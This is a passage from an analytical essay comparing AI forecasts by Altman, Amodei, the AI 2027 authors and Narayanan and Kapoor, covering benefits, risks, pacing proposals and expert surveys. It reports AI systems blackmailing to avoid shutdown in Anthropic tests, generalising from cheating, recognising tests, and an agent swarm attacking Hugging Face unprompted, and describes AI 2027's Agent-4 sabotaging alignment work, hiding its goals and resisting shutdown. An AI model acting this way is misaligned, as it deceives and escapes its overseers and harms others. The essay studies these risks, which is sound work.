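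Altman's reason for confidence is that society is resilient and adapts quickly, as it did after the industrial revolution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes much of the essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that people cannot adapt to being killed. The industrial revolution also left people better than machines at most kinds of thinking, so displaced workers had other work to move into.

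Mowshowitz also sees a tension between two goals of Altman's plan. If AI systems act on what society collectively wants, individual users can't have much freedom to direct them. Like Kurzweil and Buterin, Altman expects people to merge with machines. Mowshowitz compares this to chess, where a human and a computer playing together could for a short time beat a computer playing alone, until the human stopped adding anything.

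Altman has some excuse for being brief. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, treats the essay as a serious attempt "to inform and also persuade", and few people read a reassuring essay for its technical safety plan. Even Mowshowitz accepts that a company head who named the hard political choices too early would make enemies and gain nothing. But in 2015 Altman had written that it was sloppy and dangerous to believe such machines would be very dangerous but assume they were far off. By 2025 he no longer thought they were far off, yet he wrote less about the danger.

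In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman said he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. The following July, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

### Amodei's compressed century of medicine

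In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the benefits of AI. He first explains why he usually talks about risks. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also thinks that an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, that its leaders can start to sound like prophets, and that discussions of radical futures tend to pick up science-fiction ideas that make them hard to take seriously. He still wrote about the benefits because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed to know what they were fighting for.

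Amodei's forecast begins when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

Amodei then lists what would limit the geniuses. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets absolute limits. This method improves on Kurzweil's, which treated progress as one smooth curve.

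Amodei's estimate for biology rests on a few major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing. He guesses that scientists make about one a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. The same researchers often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool, so a cleverer scientist might have done it sooner. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

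From this he predicts treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, cancer deaths down by 95% or more, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The cancer figure doesn't quite follow from his method. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, but a hundred years at that pace would reduce them by 87%, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. The lifespan figure is shakier. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, and, as he acknowledges, slowing ageing in adults is a different problem.

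He describes all this as what could happen "if everything goes right", and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Five kinds of risk

Amodei's companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. It repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses at that level appeared somewhere in about 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

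| Risk | What Amodei fears | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act destructively on their own | Better training, inspection of models' inner workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | Unskilled attackers make biological weapons and kill millions | Filters on models, targeted laws, air purification, faster vaccines |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government, above all China's, or a company gains permanent control | Deny China advanced chips, arm democracies, outlaw mass surveillance and propaganda |
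| Economic disruption | AI displaces half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years; wealth buys political power | Better data, taxes, philanthropy |
| Indirect effects | Rapid changes to biology, dependence on AI, loss of purpose | Use trustworthy AI to foresee the problems |

On autonomy, Amodei rejects the view, close to Andreessen's, that a machine can't go wrong because it has no impulses of its own. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, because it rests on abstract reasoning about goals, while developers keep finding that models behave in ways nobody predicted. His own, less specific fear is that some of the many odd behaviours models pick up in training might be both persistent and destructive.

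Amodei cites evidence from Anthropic's own tests. When researchers told Claude that they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it where cheating was possible. It cheated, then behaved badly in unrelated ways, as if it had taken on the role of a bad person. The other bad behaviour stopped when the researchers changed the instructions to allow cheating. That fix is encouraging, but the need for it was hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also recognise some tests as tests, which makes good results on them less reassuring.

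Amodei begins his argument about biological weapons with a quotation from Joy. He adds that the same person has so far seldom had both the ability and the motive to use them, because someone with the discipline to earn a doctorate in virology usually has a career to lose. AI could give that ability to an angry person who lacks the discipline. If Amodei is right, Bostrom's arithmetic understates the danger of more people getting the means of destruction, since it assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want a massacre.

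Amodei writes that expectations of defence against biological threats "should be limited", because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment. He doesn't claim that defence will offset the danger, and relies mainly on prevention, including filters that block dangerous answers. The filters make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A less careful company could save money by leaving them out, so he wants legislation. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders who invest enough might keep up.

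Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would have the patience for months of laboratory work, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers the risk serious over several years and millions of people. He gives no probability for this or any other catastrophe, saying only that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

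In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good for newcomers but unfair to people more worried than Amodei. He objected that Amodei presents their views as quasi-religious and his own as the reasonable-sounding middle. The complaint has some merit. Amodei argues at length against the claim that disaster is inevitable, but a person who puts the chance at 30% doesn't make that claim and might still want far stronger action than he proposed in January.

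### One essay for hope and another for fear

Treating benefits and dangers separately looks better in Amodei's two long essays than in Kurzweil's or Altman's work. He could complete each argument without interruption, and readers can compare the essays because both use the same definition of powerful AI. In a footnote to the January essay, he also applies the same delay to good and bad effects, saying that many consequences of powerful AI may arrive a few years after the technology.

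But 15 months passed between the two essays. In June 2025, while discussing Altman's essay, Mowshowitz called *Machines of Loving Grace* "basically wish fulfillment" that dismissed the important concerns. Anyone who read only the 2024 essay learned how far and how soon cancer deaths might fall, but got no comparable account of what could go wrong. Even readers of both can't combine them, because one describes success and the other failure, without giving the probability of either.

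News coverage drops the remaining qualifications. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed Amodei's concerns to a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would exist within a year or two, although he had written only that there was a decent chance of it. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said the central thesis of Altman's 2025 essay, which nearly 600,000 people had read, was that AI is "all upside". The essay's short safety passage evidently made little impression. Separate essays probably help people who study the subject but mislead the larger number who see only one of them or a summary.

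### From transparency laws to a slower pace

In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would soon build the same thing, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought a "slight moderation" was possible, because denying China advanced chips could give democratic countries a lead of a few years, and they could use part of it to work more carefully.

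By June Amodei wanted binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the risks are now "clearly here", citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find ways into computer systems. He compares advanced AI to aircraft and proposes that independent experts test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

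He wants the opposite for medicine. Drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he would let regulators accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. The delay matters for his own forecast of cures, because at the current speed a drug would have to enter the process by 2028 or 2029 for doctors to prescribe it in 2036.

In the third essay of the year, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Employees of the leading companies had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in late July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous.

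Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which supports him, though Naam suspects the company was partly catching up with rivals. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Amodei thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage.

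Amodei opens the essay by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (between 2031 and 2036). He soon adds a fear that within six to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The medical dates are the same as in 2024, when he wrote of seven to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, counted from when powerful AI first existed. The September sentence omits that condition, so its dates make sense only if powerful AI has arrived or is about to.

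This is the closest either man comes to forecasting AI's benefits and dangers together, although the benefit is much larger than the harm. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, so the botnet would be a disaster but not a civilisational catastrophe. Amodei expects the damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards, but he doesn't say how fast. A reader who compared only the dated forecasts, cures for most diseases and a very expensive internet failure, might well decide that AI development should speed up.

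The case for slowing down therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which Amodei does not quantify. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose AI could prevent half of those deaths, and slowing down delayed this by two years. Slowing down would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two for alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Such a reduction would easily exceed 0.75 points if he puts the chance of extinction at several per cent, but even eliminating the risk would fall short if he puts it at one in a thousand.

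### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei still thinks he was right to reject the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023. He argues that researchers would have had little use for the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. Bostrom similarly concludes in his paper on timing that a pause is most useful once researchers can study something close to the dangerous system.

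This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out legislators. In June, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act and that governments were at least a year behind the technology. A year gained in 2023 would have given legislators another year too. His answer, also from June, is that laws written before the risks had taken shape would probably have imposed pointless tests and missed the real dangers. That may be true of detailed safety rules, but it is less convincing for simple measures such as protecting powerful models' files from theft, which don't depend on knowing exactly how a model might misbehave.

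His objection in January had been a different one, that nobody could enforce a slowdown. The September plan tries to meet it in stages:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives independent experts, such as METR's staff, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal problems and needs government support.
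- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei says pacing means that companies would take enough time to align and protect each model, not that they would halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time.

### Support and objections

Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment in his reply. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to build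 faster and that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering.

President Trump refused. Romero quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true and China is close behind, any American slowdown helps China. In January, Amodei thought China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, which would leave room for some caution. Romero also thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead, but he expects the plan to fail because governments have more power than the companies.

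As early as October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Amodei mentions such accusations in the September essay and says that Anthropic has argued for regulation despite them.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and to keep China out of global governance. Amodei's earlier essays make that reading easy to understand. In January he wanted democracies to move fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies", and in June he wanted a coalition that would deny chips to its adversaries. A Chinese official could fairly ask what China would gain by slowing down as well. Amodei needs China's cooperation for global coordination, but his chip policy makes it harder to get.

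The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not think Amodei should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the article, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the offering.

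The leader of a race does gain if everyone slows down together, since it stays ahead. But Anthropic also sells access to its newest models, so a slower pace would cost it money. As with Andreessen's firm, a financial interest is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

Karpf has a better objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are effective because the government can seriously penalize a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a release. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model, and he wants the government to require evaluators at Anthropic's competitors too. Until such laws pass, each company decides what to do with its evaluators' findings.

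Other critics think the plan asks for too little and that developers should stop altogether. Their argument is strongest if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, because when each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next, a small delay at each step may not leave enough time to understand any of the systems.

### What had changed by December

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which was the closest thing to a trial of embedded evaluators. METR gave the public an estimate of the company's acceleration that no outsider could have produced before, but other researchers could not check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

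Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and the model set a new capabilities record. Much of the work on it must have preceded the essay, and his definition of pacing allows new models if companies take time to make them safe. Still, Amodei had asked developers to slow the rate of improvement, and Anthropic's next record was above the trend.

In a second part, Amodei set out five elements that he thought any effective AI law should contain, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He called them a minimum and opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws. He also explained how Anthropic tries to improve its rivals, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies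 become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei claims that developers can make the risks of AI "very small" if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz calls this an operational excellence theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and that this pushes them to go faster, although by Amodei's own account it could set the same example from second place.

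## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Amodei called for a slower pace mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors. Seventeen months earlier, in April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) had described month by month how that process could end in human extinction. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extended the trends of the time to the end of 2026 and reasoned from there to superintelligence in December 2027.

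In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt it will bring sudden abundance or sudden catastrophe.

### From automated coding to two endings

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI models mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo's team measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, when AI can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer. It reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September.

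These figures allow for some bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its research goes only four times as fast, partly because it has limited computing power for experiments.

OpenBrain's training causes the models' goals to drift from what the company wants. The company rewards both honesty and success at hard tasks, but it can check honesty only in narrow areas. Elsewhere, a model that only seems honest scores as well as one that is. By September, the newest model, Agent-4, has almost no concern for people, and its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It secretly works on a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4.

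In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its previous model, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if they had been sabotaging that work. The company's safety researchers learn of this and write a warning memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the press. But China, which stole an earlier model in February, is only two months behind, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

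In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. AI takes over more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and by late 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. Researchers go back to models that reason in readable English, use them to find a training method that works, and keep control. This ending also has cures for many diseases by 2029, but a tiny group of people controls the AI.

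*AI 2027* therefore forecasts the benefits and dangers together. The same acceleration leads to both the cures and the weapons, and the scenario gives dates for both, but it doesn't give a probability for either ending. In the race ending, the benefits come first, so anyone judging AI by its results in 2029 would think the optimists had been right.

### Which steps come from data

Kokotajlo's team regards the forecast up to 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows".

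| Step | Date in the scenario | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do much of the routine coding | 2025–2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
| AI codes as well as the best engineers, and faster | March 2027 | METR's trend, plus an assumption that it speeds up |
| Faster AI research produces superintelligence | December 2027 | Estimates of how long people would take and how much AI would help |
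| AI systems acquire goals nobody intended | By September 2027 | Judgement, with some support from experiments |
| Fear of China keeps the company from stopping | October 2027 | Judgement, informed by war games |
| AI and robots spread through economies and armies | 2028–2029 | Judgement |
| AI kills almost everyone | 2030 | Judgement |

The AI 2027 team thinks AI could plausibly improve five times faster or slower in 2027 than the scenario shows, so the year's events could take ten weeks or five years.

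The judgements in AI 2027 draw on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out the decisions, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had also written a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step. But nobody can infer a system's future goals from its test scores, and the team calls its account of Agent-4's motives a best guess.

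In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says a vague forecast is more likely to be true than a detailed one. He still thinks working through one specific future is useful, even if that future is unlikely.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the seven steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a 21% chance. The cures have a 41% chance because they need only the three steps that lead to superintelligence and a fourth, the spread of AI through the economy. There are other routes to a catastrophe, but anyone who doubts the extinction because the story is long should also somewhat doubt the cures.

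### How the forecast has done so far

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that real progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The last row of the table comes from a later review.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
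| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
| China merges its AI projects from mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the change may come from the method, since they dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out too high. They also grade their own predictions, though they publish the individual results.

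A good grade for AI 2027's predictions so far mostly supports the first row of the earlier table. It provides little evidence about whether advanced AI will scheme against its developers, because the scenario doesn't reach that point until 2027.

The team has moved its dates in both directions. It chose 2027 as the most likely year, but Lifland's median for AI that could outdo the best coders was 2030 at the time. The forecasts moved later during 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, described the end of the world as postponed.

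By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading company will have an "automated coder", a coding AI it would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Claude Opus 4.6 and the faster trend in METR's data had impressed them. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier still.

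Since August, the forecasts have explicitly assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Members of the team are trying to slow it. The AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American AI development that month, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. If they succeed and AI advances later than forecast, the delay won't show that their technical forecast was wrong.

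### Objections to the model

The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked the mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The original model gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, infinitely many doublings take

$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10T$$

If the length of tasks AI can handle first doubles in four months, and each later doubling is faster, as assumed, AI could handle tasks of any length after 40 months, whether it starts with tasks of one second or one hour. The assumed acceleration therefore matters far more than the measured starting point.

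There is some reason to expect a curve of this kind. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings might well be easier. But the data can't yet show how strong the effect is. Lifland and his co-authors now acknowledge that people disagree strongly about it and that this leads to "vastly different predictions".

Their preferred method is now based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Let $U$ be the present speed-up, so that $U = 2$ means programmers work twice as fast. If $U - 1$ doubles every $T$ months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, the time left is

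$$t = T \log_2 \frac{19}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. These values put the date about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other values.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
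| 4 | Autumn 2027 | Late 2028 |

The range of starting values is realistic. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 on average. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the true figure is probably between METR's and the staff's.

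FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote AI 2027's timeline forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human coders as the other forecasters did.

Antena 3 also reports two objections from outside critics. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, which is true of its form but doesn't identify an error in it. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI would need many more practical skills and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete transformation of society. Narayanan and Kapoor make that second argument at length.

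### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor call a technology "normal" when people and institutions shape how it spreads and stay in control of it. A normal technology in this sense can still be important, as electricity and the internet were.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method. A program that uses the model to draft a doctor's notes is an application, and someone has to design it, test it and connect it to the hospital's records. Adoption happens when doctors change how they work, managers retrain staff and lawyers settle who is liable for mistakes. Most of the charts in the AI debate measure methods, which can improve quickly for a long time while adoption remains slow.

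Safety is one reason for the delay. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly. Safety also slows the spread of self-driving cars, because developers need experience on real roads to find rare faults but can't safely put many cars on the road until they have found them.

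Organisations also take time to change. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many used them only to replace the central steam engine and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey which found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour would rise by less than 1%.

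The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for the automation of AI research, on which *AI 2027* depends, because an AI company can automate its own research without persuading a regulator or a customer. The company writes its own software, its staff like new tools, and it can check many of the results by running the code. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also requires judgement about which experiments to run, and that many useful applications can only improve through use in the world.

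### Resilience instead of drastic prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic policies. They particularly oppose non-proliferation, which would restrict powerful models to a few approved developers. As training gets cheaper, enforcing this restriction would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. Non-proliferation would also concentrate power, and if thousands of products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all those products.

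"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, strengthen the security of essential services and help defenders use AI. Most of these measures would be useful even if the worst fears were mistaken.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. An email asking someone to click on a link might be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. The paper therefore recommends relying more on email filters and secure browsers than on models refusing to write such emails. This is an offset claim, and like Buterin's it depends on defences improving fast enough.

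*AI as Normal Technology* responds to concerns about loss of control by arguing that companies won't give an AI system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work. It considers catastrophic misalignment too speculative to justify drastic measures. But in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is dangerous because it behaves well enough in tests to earn more power. Testing in low-stakes work protects people only if the system behaves similarly when the stakes are high, and a system that recognised the tests might not.

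Resilience also assumes that people can recover, which they couldn't do after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the mere possibility of extinction can't justify every restriction, especially one that creates its own dangers. So they disagree with Kokotajlo's team partly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

### The exchange between the two camps

Scott Alexander, the blogger who made the text of *AI 2027* more readable, replied with the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that earlier inventions are a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt AI, because many employees had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to redesign anything, and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption.

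Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They think user counts exaggerate the speed of change, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who has reorganised a business around it. Long after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, only a small share of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

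In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do almost any mental work and adapt to new jobs as people do. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. Both groups want AI companies to be transparent and governments to understand what the companies are building, and both think a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

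That agreement makes the dispute easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look much more plausible if the leading companies still need most of their researchers in 2030. If a company has automated nearly all of its research by then, the history of electric motors will be much less relevant.

### Slow benefits and fast harms

Programming is the best place to look for fast adoption, because the users are experts and can test the results immediately. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. The company's total revenue had been growing tenfold each year. That can't last, because at that rate a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $100 trillion in four years, close to the world's annual output.

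The productivity figures are more modest. Epoch AI studied 41 engineers who work on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. AI models made these estimates, which Epoch treats as an upper limit on the time saved because the engineers might have built something simpler without AI. The engineers also work for a leading AI company, so few other people's work is likely to have changed as quickly.

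Both sets of figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than a forecast of immediate abundance. Revenue shows that people will pay for AI, but not how much more they produce with it. The gain to the whole economy depends on how many people use AI well. If 5% of workers do, and it makes them 20% more productive, total output rises by about 1%.

Some harms don't depend on adoption in this way. In the same example, about eight million American workers would have a capable AI system, and a single one of them might be able to cause a catastrophe by misusing it. A loss of control might happen before a system has any customers; the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own. A dangerous system can exist years before most companies have learned to use safer versions of it.

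This asymmetry has exceptions. A mathematician needs only one AI system to prove a theorem, and everyone can then use the result. Among the harms, mass unemployment and general dependence on AI require very wide adoption. The takeover in *AI 2027* also partly requires it, because the AI waits until armies and factories rely on it. If generals and factory managers adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that version of the takeover would come much later. Kokotajlo's team supposes that the AI could attempt an open coup as early as the end of 2027, but with a greater risk of failure.

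A single attacker also faces obstacles, which can slow criminal uses of AI just as other obstacles slow its adoption in hospitals. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory skills, and a hacker still needs a target with weak security.

But most defences need wide adoption to be effective, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI may write a security fix in an hour, yet the fix protects only the hospitals that install it. If 95% of 6,000 hospitals install it, 300 remain exposed, and an attacker can look for those. The more slowly new technology spreads, the longer it takes to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Governments can speed up some defences, for example by requiring automatic updates, but they would have to act long before the danger arrived.

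### What each view implies about the benefits

The dangers and the promised cures in *AI 2027* both depend on AI soon doing research much faster than people, so anyone who takes the dangers seriously for that reason should take the cures seriously too. Delaying superintelligence would then mean that some people die who could have been cured. That loss looks small in the scenario because the slowdown ending reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months after the race ending, and diseases are still being cured by 2029. If alignment took ten extra years, many people would die waiting. Kokotajlo's team could still defend the delay, because a cure in 2029 would do little for people who are killed in 2030.

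If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Amodei's century of medical progress will take longer than five to ten years. Their view also weakens Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay, because if hospitals are years behind the best models, releasing the next model a year later may do patients very little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against strict controls then has to rest mainly on the dangers of concentrated power and brittle defences, which they already emphasize most.

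An investor who promises cures within a decade can't consistently dismiss the dangers by saying that technology always spreads slowly. Someone can consistently expect slow benefits and fast harms, but only for harms that a single user or system could cause.

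## Surveys and forecasting studies of capability and risk

Kokotajlo's team expects faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and also more danger. Surveys of larger groups suggest a weaker link between the two expectations. Experts think faster progress would be more dangerous, but the groups that expect AI sooner are not always more worried. The dispute about risk may therefore not be largely about speed, and a few more years of measurements may not settle it.

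### What AI researchers have answered since 2016

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. It asks for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. Since 2022 it has also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

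*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart led and which had 2,778 respondents. Their median answer to the extinction question was 5%. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Someone who believes that AI will become very powerful has a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes plausible, both good and bad.

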